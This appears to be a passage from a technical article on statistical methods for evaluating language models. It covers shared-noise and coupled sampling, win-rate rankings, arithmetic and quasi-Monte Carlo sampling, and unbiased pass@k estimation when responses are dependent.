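With independent noise, m1 beats m2 on the first prompt with probability 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 and beats m3 with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. On the second prompt, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.11. The four probabilities average 0.1545. With shared noise, m1 never wins on the first prompt, because both opponents give the preferred answer whenever it does. Its chances on the second prompt stay the same, so its average falls to 0.0525.

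From best to worst, the models rank m3, m2, m1 under independent noise and m1, m3, m2 under shared noise. More samples wouldn't make the rankings agree, because they are based on exact probabilities. Independent noise produces many lucky wins, which shared noise turns into ties. Models m2 and m3 gain enough more of these wins than m1 to overtake it, and unlucky losses don't count against any model.

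Subtracting losses from wins removes the disagreement. If every score is 0 or 1, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1 gives exactly A − B. The average of A − B depends only on each model's own success rate, so it is the same under any exact sampler. Both schemes then rank the models m1, m3, m2, which is also their order by average success.

This remedy can fail if responses have more than two grades. A win by one grade then counts as much as a win by two, so wins minus losses no longer equals a difference between average scores. Suppose model A's one-token answer is equally likely to be fair or good, while model B's is poor 20% of the time, fair 18% and good 62%. With independent noise, B wins 31% of comparisons and loses 29%. With a shared race, B wins 18.9% and loses 20%, so A ranks higher instead.

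*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge with circular preferences creates a more extreme problem. Suppose the judge prefers response X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and two models each produce the three responses equally often. One coupling pairs the responses so that the first model always wins, and another so that it always loses. With independent draws, the two models win equally often. An evaluator can avoid both problems by having the judge grade each response separately on a numerical scale and comparing the average grades.

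### Which win-rate should an evaluator report?

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also measured win-rates, using GPT-4o as a judge that could declare ties. Six Llama models answered 500 questions that real users had asked chatbots, with ten seeds each. Three of the models had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the other three were quantised versions of the largest. Sharing noise made the 8-bit version tie 24% more often with the original 8-billion-parameter model, and 11–15% more often with the other two quantised versions.

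Under independent noise, the 8-bit version shared first place with the original. Under shared noise, it fell to second. The same comparison in two other model families gave a different result:

| Model | Average win-rate, shared (rank) | Average win-rate, independent (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.367 (1) | 0.386 (1) |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit | 0.356 (2) | 0.383 (1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.315 (3) | 0.328 (2) |
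| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | 0.321 (2) | 0.326 (2) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.276 (4) | 0.292 (2) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, 8-bit | 0.284 (2) | 0.295 (2) |

Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in an independent comparison may be "confounded by the randomness" of generation, and that shared noise may give more intuitive rankings. Their argument is reasonable, because if two models receive the same prompt and the same random numbers, only the models can explain a difference in their responses. In the three-model example, shared noise ranks the models by how often they give the preferred answer, while independent noise does not.

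Fresh random numbers do not confound the comparison in the usual sense, because they favour neither model. With enough samples, the independent win-rate converges to the probability that a new response from one model beats a new response from the other. Users who compare two chatbots side by side also see independent draws. A shared-noise win-rate depends on the sampler as well as the models, so the race and inverse-CDF sampling can give different values for the same two models, even though both are exact.

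The Qwen and Mistral results also weaken the claim that shared noise gives more intuitive rankings. In both families, the 8-bit version ranked above the original under shared noise, although quantisation usually reduces quality slightly.

Average win-rates under shared noise also penalise models that closely resemble others in the comparison. Sharing noise produces more ties between similar models, and a tie doesn't count as a win. The 8-bit Llama's average fell by 2.6 points, while the 1-billion-parameter model, which resembled none of the others, lost only 0.1. An evaluator who wants to predict users' preferences should therefore report the independent win-rate and reserve shared noise for differences in average scores.

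### Matching whole responses

A shared race matches tokens one at a time, and its benefit fades once the texts diverge. Two methods from 2026 instead try to give several models the same complete response. They apply a maximal coupling to whole responses, so no other exact method can make a given pair of models produce the same response more often.

Zhang and colleagues compare updated versions of a model with the base model using a sampler called *Independent Star*. It applies the keep-or-replace procedure described earlier for single tokens to whole responses. The base model writes a response X, and each updated model copies it with probability min(1, pⱼ(X)/p₀(X)), where p₀ is the base model's probability and pⱼ is the updated model's. Nobody can list every possible replacement for a whole response, so an updated model that doesn't copy X generates new responses Z until the sampler accepts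 one, which it does with probability max(0, 1 − p₀(Z)/pⱼ(Z)).

The extra generation averages one attempt per comparison, however similar the two models are. If the total variation distance between their response distributions is δ, the update fails to copy with probability δ. Each new response then passes with probability δ, so the software needs 1/δ attempts on average after a failed copy. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) shows that these factors cancel for the same procedure. The attempts are unevenly distributed across comparisons. At δ = 0.01, 99 comparisons in 100 typically need no new response and the remaining one needs about 100. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 attempts per prompt and updated model in each repetition.

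Setting the same seed for every model doesn't reproduce this procedure, because the software needs the probability of each complete response under both models. But when the models give identical responses, the procedure saves scoring as well as sampling. If a paid judge or a human expert grades the responses, one grade can be used for every model that produced the same text.

Wen extends this to many models with *tree-coupled A/B testing*. It usually isn't possible to have a maximal coupling between every pair of three or more models at once. Wen therefore connects the models in a tree and couples each one only to its parent. The first model in the tree needs one score per round, and every mismatch between a parent and child requires one more. Over T rounds, the total is

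number of scores = T + number of mismatches.

For four models with a 10% chance of a mismatch on each of the three connections, this averages 1.3 scores per round instead of 4. If the models almost never agree, the results are still exact but little is saved. The tree can connect every other model to one base model, which suits comparisons with that model, or connect each model to a similar one, which requires a pilot run to find out which models are similar.

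Wen tested the method on stored decisions from 12 models on RewardBench, where models choose the better of two responses, and from six model-and-prompt combinations on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark. The method matched the precision of full independent testing with about 80% of the scores on RewardBench and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With equal numbers of scores, a tree connecting similar models reduced the median squared error of the differences by about 67% on RewardBench and 31% on MMLU-Pro. These tests provide little evidence about long text, because each model's choice on a question was fixed and each response was at most one option from a short list.

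Zhang and colleagues tested both types of coupling on open-ended responses of up to 768 tokens. They combined them with Contrast-Aware Feedback Acquisition (CAFA), a scoring method that identifies which scores will affect the requested result before any are collected. If a base model and its update produce the same response, its score cancels from the difference and isn't needed. Scores can also cancel across draws. If the two models produce X and Y in one draw and Y and X in the next, the average difference is zero whatever the scores are. The standard error still requires both scores, since the individual differences may be large.

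The first experiment compared Qwen2.5 1.5B with three versions of it that had each received only eight small training updates. The second compared the same base model with checkpoints after 10, 50 and 250 steps of reinforcement learning. It used 128 prompts and 16 draws per prompt. Every method except independent sampling used CAFA.

| Sampling method | Small updates: scores needed | Small updates: standard error | Reinforcement learning: scores needed | Reinforcement learning: total cost | Reinforcement learning: standard error relative to independent |
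|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8,133 | 0.031 | 8,170 | $2.29 | 1 |
| Shared token noise | 5,170 | 0.019 | 7,853 | $2.24 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Tree | 917 | 0.011 | 4,950 | $2.04 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Independent Star | 1,191 | 0.010 | 5,424 | $2.02 | 0.72–0.77 |

Shared token noise reduced the variance even with long responses, by about 64% for the small updates and 23–32% in the reinforcement-learning experiment. But it rarely produced identical complete responses in that experiment, so it barely reduced the number of scores needed. Independent Star reduced the variance there by 40–49% and needed a third fewer scores. Eight draws per prompt with Independent Star could match the precision of 16 independent draws, which reduced the resources needed by 46–51%. The researchers chose that precision threshold after seeing the results, so the saving may not hold elsewhere.

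Most of this saving came from the coupling. On the same Independent Star responses, CAFA removed only 3–4% of the scores that remained after the software reused scores for identical text. It removed 60–80% if the evaluator wanted only the difference between the base model and the 10-step checkpoint, which were still very similar. The saving disappeared if the evaluator also wanted the base model's average score, because that score no longer cancels.

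The best method also depends on the price of scoring. When Zhang and colleagues cut the judge's price to a quarter of its original level, shared token noise became the cheapest method at 16 draws per prompt. Scoring costs almost nothing on a benchmark that checks answers automatically, so there is little to save and the simpler method may be better.

### When pairing seeds doesn't help

Sharing seeds reduces error only if the seed affects both outcomes in the same direction. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared government tax policies trained with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households. Each of 22 seeds determined the starting conditions, the random events and the training of both policies. The paired outcomes were strongly correlated, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.99 across three training objectives.

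In one set of runs, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis used the pairing. Ignoring the pairing in the same runs widened it to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma calculates that, for outcomes with equal variance, r paired runs estimate a difference as precisely as r/(1 − ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. Each paired run is therefore equivalent to about three independent runs at a correlation of 0.68, and about 100 at 0.99.

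Sharma suggests that each seed led training towards one of a few types of tax policy, and that adding a basic income rarely changed which one, so the seed had a lasting effect on the outcome. A language model's seed may have no comparable effect, because it supplies new noise for every token, and the same noise can affect the two texts differently once they diverge. High correlations in a simulator are therefore weak evidence that paired seeds will help with long responses.

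Pairing gives the same precision as independent sampling when the correlation is zero, but needs 50% more runs to match it when the correlation is −0.5. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found some pairs of models with correlations at or below zero on GSM8K and HumanEval, but in those cases the two schemes needed about the same number of samples. An evaluator can check a new pair of models by estimating the correlation within each prompt in a small pilot.

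The evaluator should also calculate the standard error from the difference between the two scores in each pair. In the refusal example, 196 pairs give a standard error of one percentage point, but the formula for independent responses would give 2.9 points, as if the responses had not been paired.

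## Can several responses be spread out while each remains an exact sample?

An evaluator measuring one model can make its responses depend on one another so that they repeat each other less. If a model refuses half the time, ten independent responses contain between four and six refusals only about 66% of the time. The measured rate would be more precise if ten responses nearly always contained about five refusals. *Arithmetic sampling* can come close to this because it generates a whole response from a single random number between 0 and 1. Spreading these numbers evenly tends to spread out the responses, and each response is still an exact sample as long as its own number is uniformly distributed.

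### One random number for a whole response

*Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) uses an idea from data compression. Each possible response gets its own subinterval of the line from 0 to 1, whose length equals the response's probability. A uniform random number u falls in a given subinterval with probability equal to its length, so the response whose subinterval contains u is an exact sample from the model.

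There are far too many responses to list, but software can find the right subinterval one token at a time. At each step, it uses inverse-CDF sampling to pick the token whose segment contains u. If that segment starts at l and has length p, the software then computes

u′ = (u − l)/p,

which is u's relative position within the segment, and uses u′ to pick the next token.

Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, the second token is A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75. After B, A and B are equally likely. The response AA has the subinterval from 0 to 0.15, AB from 0.15 to 0.60, BA from 0.60 to 0.80, and BB from 0.80 to 1. If u is 0.72, the first token is B, because u falls in B's segment, which starts at 0.6 and has length 0.4. The rescaled number is (0.72 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.3. Since 0.3 is below 0.5, the second token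 is A. The response is BA, whose subinterval contains 0.72.

The rescaling avoids the earlier problem with reusing noise from one token to the next. If u is uniform and falls in a given segment, it is equally likely to be anywhere in that segment, so u′ is uniform between 0 and 1 whichever first token was chosen. It therefore works as well as a fresh random number, at least until a long response uses up the digits that a computer stores for u.

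The method works with any temperature or truncation setting and adds little computing time. Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, measured about 2 extra microseconds per token, compared with 500 to 1,200 for the model's own computation. Each response needs only its own u, so different machines can generate the responses at the same time.

### Four ways to spread the numbers

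Fixed, evenly spaced numbers would give a biased estimate. In an example from Vilnis and colleagues, a model writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the evaluator draws one response using u = 0.5, so the response is always A. *Randomised quasi-Monte Carlo* methods avoid this bias by spreading the numbers evenly while keeping each one uniformly distributed on its own.

The simplest is the antithetic pair, u and 1 − u. For k responses, a *randomly shifted lattice* uses k equally spaced numbers and moves them all by the same random amount Δ:

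uᵢ = (i − 1)/k + Δ, for i = 1 to k.

Any number that passes 1 wraps around to the start of the interval. With k = 4 and Δ = 0.3, the numbers are 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.05, which give AB, AB, BB and AA in the two-token example. Each number is uniformly distributed because Δ is.

*Stratification* divides the line into k equal parts, called strata, and draws one number independently in each. Without shuffling, the first response would always come from the first stratum, so Li and colleagues shuffle the numbers to make each one uniform over the whole line. Shuffling doesn't change the average of the responses, so it matters only if someone uses them individually.

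*Token-level Sobol sampling* gives each token position its own number instead of rescaling a single number, so a response of up to n tokens corresponds to a point in an n-dimensional cube. A randomised Sobol sequence, a standard construction from numerical integration, spreads k such points over the cube. Li and colleagues explain that this evens out the choices at each token position but not whole responses, so they expected it to spread responses less well than a lattice or strata.

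A lattice controls how often each response appears. With ten points, a response with probability 0.25 appears two or three times, and one with probability below 0.1 appears at most once. Sato notes that with k points, a response with probability of at least 1/k is certain to appear.

### What spreading does to a measured rate

The measured rate is unbiased under all four schemes, because each response is an exact sample. Its variance depends on where the responses with the behaviour lie between 0 and 1.

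Suppose the responses that show the behaviour fill a single interval of length 0.1. Ten lattice points are 0.1 apart, so exactly one always falls in the interval. The measured rate is therefore always 10%, with a standard error of zero. With ten independent responses, the standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9/10), or 9.5 percentage points. If the interval has length 0.15, one or two lattice points fall in it with equal probability, and the standard error is 5 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for independent responses. In general, if the interval has length p and there are k responses, the variance of the measured rate is f(1 − f)/k², where f is the fractional part of kp. The standard error is at most 0.5/k, so it shrinks roughly as 1/k, compared with 1/√k for independent responses.

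The lattice can also do much worse than independent sampling. If we cut the line into ten equal strips, the lattice puts one point at the same position in each strip. If the behaviour fills the first tenth of every strip, either all ten points hit it or all ten miss. The ten responses then contain no more information than one, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The table gives the variance for several arrangements, each with a true rate of 10% and ten responses.

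| Where the behaviour lies | Independent | Stratified | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.05 and 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.05 and 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| The first 0.01 of every tenth | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.090 |

The fourth row shows that the lattice can be slightly worse than independent sampling with only two intervals, if the distance between them is a multiple of the lattice spacing. Antithetic pairs have a similar weakness. If the behaviour lies between 0.45 and 0.55, u and 1 − u are always both inside that interval or both outside it, so the variance is twice that of two independent responses.

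Stratified points are never worse than independent ones. Let pᵢ be the probability that a number drawn in stratum i gives a response with the behaviour. The draws are independent, so their variances add up:

Var = (1/k²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p(1 − p)/k − (1/k²) Σ (pᵢ − p)².

The first term on the right is the variance under independent sampling, and the second can only reduce it. Stratification therefore helps to the extent that the behaviour is more common in some strata than in others.

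Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2016), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, prove the same result for any numerical score. They studied particle filters, which track a moving object by repeatedly resampling many weighted guesses. They also construct an example in which the lattice's variance doesn't fall as the number of points grows, because the pattern being sampled becomes finer as the lattice does. A language model's subintervals are fixed, so for a given prompt a large enough lattice gives the right rate. In the particle filter example, shuffling the guesses first made the lattice about as good as stratification, and Douc and colleagues suspect that such bad cases are rare. *Central limit theorem for the stratified resampling mechanism* (2023) mentions a second counterexample to the lattice, by Gerber and colleagues.

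The exact spacing matters too. Vilnis and colleagues define their method with N points spaced 1/(N + 1) apart, which leaves one gap twice as wide as the others. With ten such points, the estimate for the first behaviour in the table would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, not zero. Their proof of zero variance, however, uses a spacing of 1/N, as Li and colleagues' lattice does.

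### Why behaviours defined by meaning are scattered

Responses that begin with the same tokens lie next to each other on the line, but responses that mean the same thing may not. A refusal can start with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", which can be far apart in the vocabulary. Both correct and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem can start in many ways.

Stratification therefore helps more when the first few tokens predict the behaviour well. With 16 strata, the stratum fixes only the first four binary digits of u, which usually determine only the beginning of the response. Suppose a model refuses half the time, and its opening words nearly determine whether it refuses, so that the refusal rate is 95% in half of the strata and 5% in the others. By the formula above, stratification removes 81% of the variance. If a model instead solves a problem half the time, and the success rate is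 60% in half of the strata and 40% in the others, stratification removes only 4%. Long chains of reasoning are probably closer to the second case, since a mistake hundreds of tokens later can change the answer.

Changing the order of the vocabulary can bring similar responses closer together. The samples stay exact under any order that doesn't depend on u. Sato arranges the tokens in a loop so that neighbours have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. This takes at most a few minutes per model. In one example, a small Qwen model had to name a day when most people call home. With the standard order, three lattice points produced answers that began "Christmas", "christmas" and "Halloween". With the new order, the answers began "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother".

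On ProtoQA, a set of questions with many acceptable answers, Sato drew three answers per question from four small models. Lattice sampling covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of people's common answers than independent sampling. The new order added at most another 0.33 points. This gain may be small partly because a token order can only bring together responses that first differ in similar tokens. It can't group two long arguments that begin differently but reach the same conclusion.

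### What experiments found

Vilnis and colleagues tested how precisely arithmetic sampling estimates an average. They trained a small model, T5-base, to translate English into French or Romanian and to summarise news articles, and scored its responses by word overlap with a reference text. For each of 100 inputs, they estimated the model's average score 100 times with arithmetic sampling and 100 times with independent sampling. The standard deviation of the estimates was always lower with arithmetic sampling. At about 16 responses it was half as large, so 16 responses gave roughly the precision of 64 independent ones.

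The method suits translation because a sentence has relatively few likely translations, so each can fill a sizeable subinterval. The gains were clearest at low temperatures, where the model concentrates its probability on even fewer translations. Vilnis and colleagues acknowledge that real responses occupy too many subintervals for their zero-variance theorem to apply directly.

Other published gains are in scores computed from several responses together. When Vilnis and colleagues scored only the best of ten French translations, spreading out the responses raised the average BLEU score, which measures word overlap on a 100-point scale, from 45.90 to 46.62. The average over all translations stayed about the same, as it should with an exact sampler.

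In *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024) tested majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among 40 responses as the model's answer. On GSM8K, arithmetic sampling raised accuracy by 4.75 percentage points for Gemma 7B and 3.25 for Llama 2 7B. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the gains were 0.1 and 1.05 points. The researchers attribute the difference to GSM8K's open-ended solutions, which leave more room for diversity.

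They also picked, from each set of translations, the one most similar to the rest. With five translations per sentence, arithmetic sampling improved the average on COMET, an automatic quality score, by 0.45 to 0.89 percentage points. The comparison with independent sampling slightly favoured arithmetic sampling, because the researchers drew the five independent translations with replacement from a pool of 40. About 23% of those sets would therefore have contained the same draw twice.

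These results are useful to someone who wants better answers, but they don't show that arithmetic sampling measures a rate more precisely. If one laboratory reports majority-vote accuracy with independent samples and another with a lattice, their scores for the same model could differ by several points.

### Why one lattice has no error bar

The ten responses from a lattice all depend on one random number, the shift Δ, so they can't show how much the measured rate would change with a different shift. The usual formula for the standard error isn't reliable here, as with other dependent responses. For the first behaviour in the table, it gives 9.5 percentage points when the true standard error is zero. For the last, it gives zero when the true standard error is 30 points.

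The remedy is to repeat the lattice with new, independent shifts. With R lattices, each giving a measured rate m_r, the overall estimate m is their average, and its standard error is

√( Σ (m_r − m)² / (R(R − 1)) ).

*Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) gives R = 15 as a typical number of lattices. It computes the confidence interval from Student's t distribution, which allows for the small number of lattices, and then widens it by a safety factor. Before that widening, a 95% interval extends 2.14 standard errors either side of the estimate with 15 lattices, 3.18 with four, and 12.7 with two.

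Repeating a small lattice gives a somewhat less precise estimate than using one large lattice. Suppose a behaviour fills an interval of length 0.15 and the evaluator can collect 160 responses. A single lattice of 160 would have a standard error of at most 0.3 percentage points, but the evaluator would have no way to estimate it. Sixteen lattices of ten have a standard error of 1.25 points, compared with 2.8 for independent responses. *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared several ways of dividing a fixed number of points into sets when measuring the average brightness and pixel values of generated images, and found that fifty sets of 64 gave the shortest confidence intervals. The best division for text could be quite different.

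A few repetitions can also agree by luck. If the behaviour fills the first tenth of every strip, four lattices will all miss it 66% of the time, and the evaluator will report a rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) attributes the problem to most of the sample being dependent, with an independent part too small for the usual large-sample theory. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) studies one alternative, which is to use intervals that are valid for any number of repetitions.

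The problem is smaller in an evaluation with hundreds of prompts, provided each prompt gets its own shift. If the evaluator wants to generalise to similar prompts, the spread of the per-prompt rates gives a valid standard error. Two lattices per prompt are enough to estimate the standard error for the fixed set of prompts. A quarter of the squared difference between a prompt's two rates estimates the variance of their average. Each of these estimates is very noisy, but averaging them over hundreds of prompts greatly reduces the noise.

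### Sampling without replacement

Sampling without replacement also avoids repeated responses. In the exponential race, this means returning the first k tokens to arrive instead of only the winner, which is usually called the *Gumbel-top-k* trick. It's equivalent to drawing a token, removing it, rescaling the remaining probabilities and drawing again.

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, extend this to whole responses with *stochastic beam search*. In the race, every possible response has an arrival time, and a partial text has the arrival time of the earliest response that begins with it. The software generates these times from the first token onwards and keeps the k earliest partial texts at each step. This finds the first k complete responses without listing the others, and computation grows only in proportion to k and the response length. But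 the software has to compare all the partial texts after every token, so it can't generate the responses separately as arithmetic sampling can.

When responses are drawn without replacement, the first is an exact sample but the later ones are not. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, token 3 is drawn second with probability 0.6 × 0.1/0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.193. If token 3 is the behaviour of interest, averaging the two draws gives it an expected rate of (0.1 + 0.193)/2 = 14.6%, although its true rate is 10%. Drawing all three tokens would give every token a rate of 33%.

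The evaluator can correct this with importance weights. The race provides them if the software also records the arrival time τ of response k + 1. A response with probability π(y) arrives before a fixed time τ with probability 1 − e^(−π(y)τ), so each of the k responses gets the weight

π(y)/(1 − e^(−π(y)τ)).

Adding up the weights of the responses that show the behaviour gives an unbiased estimate of its rate. The evaluator needs each response's full probability.

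Sampling without replacement is most useful when a model has only a few likely responses. Kool and colleagues used it to estimate the average quality of translations with low variance. But long responses rarely repeat word for word, so forbidding repeats changes little. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) also criticizes these methods for counting two responses as similar only if they are identical.

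### Methods that change the distribution

That paper's own method, PoolDPP, selects for differences in meaning. It generates a pool of candidates and computes an embedding for each. It then picks a set at random, favouring sets whose members are probable under the model but have dissimilar embeddings. On GSM8K, this made the solutions more diverse, but the sets were not noticeably more likely to contain a correct one.

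When a method favours dissimilar responses, the chance of picking a response depends on the other candidates, so the chosen responses no longer follow the model's distribution. Suppose 95 of 100 candidates refuse a harmful request in similar words, while the other five comply in different ways. The method will tend to take more than 5% of its picks from the compliant responses. This is useful for finding examples of harmful compliance, but the share of compliant responses in the chosen set is too high an estimate of how often the model complies.

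Raising the temperature, rewording the prompt and further training also generally change the distribution, as Sato notes. To correct the resulting rate, an evaluator must know how likely the method was to produce each response. For a higher temperature, this can be calculated from the next-token probabilities. For a method that rewords the prompt or shows the model its earlier answers, the evaluator may have to sum the probability over every prompt or earlier answer that could have come first.

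## What happens to pass@k and similar scores when responses are dependent?

The most common score computed from several responses is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one response each, and 70.2% with 100 responses each, where a problem counted as solved if any response was correct.

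Dependence between responses can change pass@k a lot, even when pass@1 stays the same. Suppose each response has a 10% chance of solving a task, so pass@1 is 0.10. If ten responses are independent, they all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, so pass@10 is 0.651. If they are identical, they all succeed or fail together, and pass@10 is 0.10. If the sampler ensures that exactly one of the ten succeeds, pass@10 is 1.

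### How the standard estimator works

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw k responses and record whether any succeeds. This gives one yes or no per prompt, which is a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (200 in their tests, for k up to 100) and count the number c that succeed. Their estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. C(n, k) counts all the sets of k responses, and C(n − c, k) counts the sets that contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the share of sets with at least one success. A benchmark's score is the average over its prompts.

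Suppose two of five responses succeed and k is 2. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 0.7. With 200 responses, the two counts are too large to handle comfortably, so software multiplies small factors instead:

C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) = ∏ (1 − k/i), for i = n − c + 1 to n.

In the example, this is (1 − 2/4) × (1 − 2/5) = 0.3, as before.

If the responses are independent and each succeeds with probability p, any set of k responses chosen before seeing the results has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. By linearity of expectation, the expected share of all-failure sets is also (1 − p)^k, even though the sets overlap, so the estimate is unbiased. Chen and colleagues prove the same result from the binomial distribution of c, which also requires independent responses. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026)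 likewise treats the estimate as the chance that a randomly chosen set of k runs contains a success, and assumes that the runs are independent.

### Where it goes wrong

If the responses are dependent, the probability that all k responses in a set fail may no longer be (1 − p)^k, and it may differ between sets. The estimator's expected value is then the average, over all sets of k, of the probability that the set contains a success. For k = 1, this is still p. For k = n, there is only one set, so the estimate is correct for the sampler that produced the responses. For values in between, most of the sets may be very different from what the sampler would produce if it drew only k responses.

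Suppose the solutions to the 10% task fill a single interval of length 0.1 on the line from 0 to 1, and an evaluator draws 20 responses from a randomly shifted lattice. Exactly two responses always succeed, so the standard formula for pass@10 always gives 1 − C(18, 10)/C(20, 10) = 0.763. This is too high for ten independent responses, which would contain a success with probability 0.651, and too low for ten lattice responses, which would always contain one.

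### How far dependence can move pass@k

Li and colleagues prove a ceiling on pass@k for every exact sampler. Let Sⱼ be the event that response j succeeds. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

pass@k ≤ P(S₁) + … + P(Sₖ) = kp.

A probability also can't exceed 1, so pass@k is at most min(1, kp). When kp is at most 1, a sampler reaches this bound exactly when no two of its responses ever succeed together. Pass@k is always at least p, because the first response alone succeeds with probability p.

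Independent sampling falls furthest below the ceiling when k = 1/p. On a hard problem, it then succeeds about 63% of the time (1 − 1/e), while the ceiling is 100%. So an exact sampler can never raise pass@k by more than about 37 percentage points over independent sampling. The possible gain is much smaller on very easy or very hard problems. With p = 0.001 and k = 10, for example, the ceiling is 1% and independent sampling reaches 0.996%.

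Whether a scheme gets near the ceiling depends on where the solutions lie. For the arrangements considered earlier, each with p = 0.1, pass@10 is:

| Where the solutions lie | Independent | Stratified | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.651 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.651 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.05 and 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.651 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.05 and 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.651 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
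| The first 0.01 of every tenth | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.10 |

With lattice sampling, pass@k can reach its upper bound or fall to its lower bound. Stratified sampling never gives a lower pass@k than independent sampling. If pᵢ is the success probability in stratum i, all k responses fail with probability ∏ (1 − pᵢ). When the average of the pᵢ is fixed at p, this product is largest if they are all equal, and it is then (1 − p)^k, the probability that k independent responses all fail.

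### An estimator for evenly spaced responses

Li and colleagues avoid the problem with the standard formula by using only sets that a lattice could have produced. If eight lattice responses are numbered from 0 to 7, the even-numbered ones come from four points spaced 1/4 apart, and so do the odd-numbered ones. To estimate pass@4, the evaluator checks whether each set contains a success and averages the two results. For pass@2, the four sets are 0 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7.

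The proof takes one line of algebra. Take every s-th point of an N-point lattice, starting from point r, and let m = N/s be the number of points taken. The j-th of them is

(r + sj)/N + Δ = j/m + (Δ + r/N),

where numbers past 1 wrap around. These are the points of an m-point lattice with shift Δ + r/N. Since Δ is uniform, Δ + r/N is uniform after wrapping. Each set therefore has exactly the same distribution as a fresh lattice of m points, and the share of sets with a success is an unbiased estimate of the lattice's own pass@m. All the sets share one shift and so depend on one another, but that doesn't affect the average.

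Li and colleagues call this a "dyadic bootstrap" and state it for lattices whose size is a power of two, though the proof only requires that m divide N. Amballa and colleagues had already used a similar method to test how well majority voting does with 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 or 20 responses. They took evenly spaced subsets, with a random starting point, from 40 responses per question.

In the earlier example with 20 responses, each of the two ten-point lattices contains exactly one success, so the estimate is 1, which is correct for a lattice. The estimator uses the positions of the successes as well as their number. If responses 2 and 3 of eight succeed, the odd-numbered and even-numbered sets of four each contain a success, and the estimate of pass@4 is 1. If responses 2 and 4 succeed, only the even-numbered set contains a success, and the estimate is 0.5. The standard formula gives 0.786 in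 both cases. The lattice estimate can't be computed from the number of successes alone, so an evaluator has to record which point produced each response.

The method has few sets to average. Eight responses contain 70 sets of four, but only two are lattices. The estimate for a single prompt can be very noisy, so the method works best with many prompts.

Stratified responses need a different rule for estimating pass@k. The evaluator merges neighbouring strata into k equal blocks and picks one response at random from each. Averaged over every possible pick, the estimate is 1 minus the product of the blocks' failure rates. With eight strata and k = 4, if one block has one success and one failure and the other three have only failures, the estimate is 1 − ½ = 0.5. For token-level Sobol sampling, Li and colleagues use consecutive blocks of the Sobol sequence, since each is a valid smaller set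 of the same kind.

### What QuasiMoTTo saved

Li and colleagues tested their method, QuasiMoTTo, on four kinds of puzzle: Countdown, Maze, Sudoku and 1D-ARC. In Countdown, the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. In Maze, it writes a list of moves from start to exit. In 1D-ARC, it infers a rule from a few rows of numbers and applies it to a new row.

For the first three tasks, the researchers used a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. They first trained it on 50,000 correct question-and-answer pairs, because models without this training struggled with the format and gave some correct solutions zero probability. For 1D-ARC, they used the 2-billion-parameter version without this training. On each task, every sampling scheme used the same model and prompts, with a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.95. Responses had at most 32 tokens for Countdown and Maze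 and 280 for the other two tasks.

The lattice had a higher pass@k than independent sampling at every k on all four tasks, which explains the 25–47% saving mentioned earlier. Stratified and Sobol sampling also helped, but less. The lattice's scores were close to the ceiling averaged over the puzzles, so no other exact sampler could have done much better. The saving is about as large as the ceiling allows. For example, on a puzzle with p = 0.1, seven responses at the ceiling give a pass rate of 0.70, which is higher than the rate for ten independent responses.

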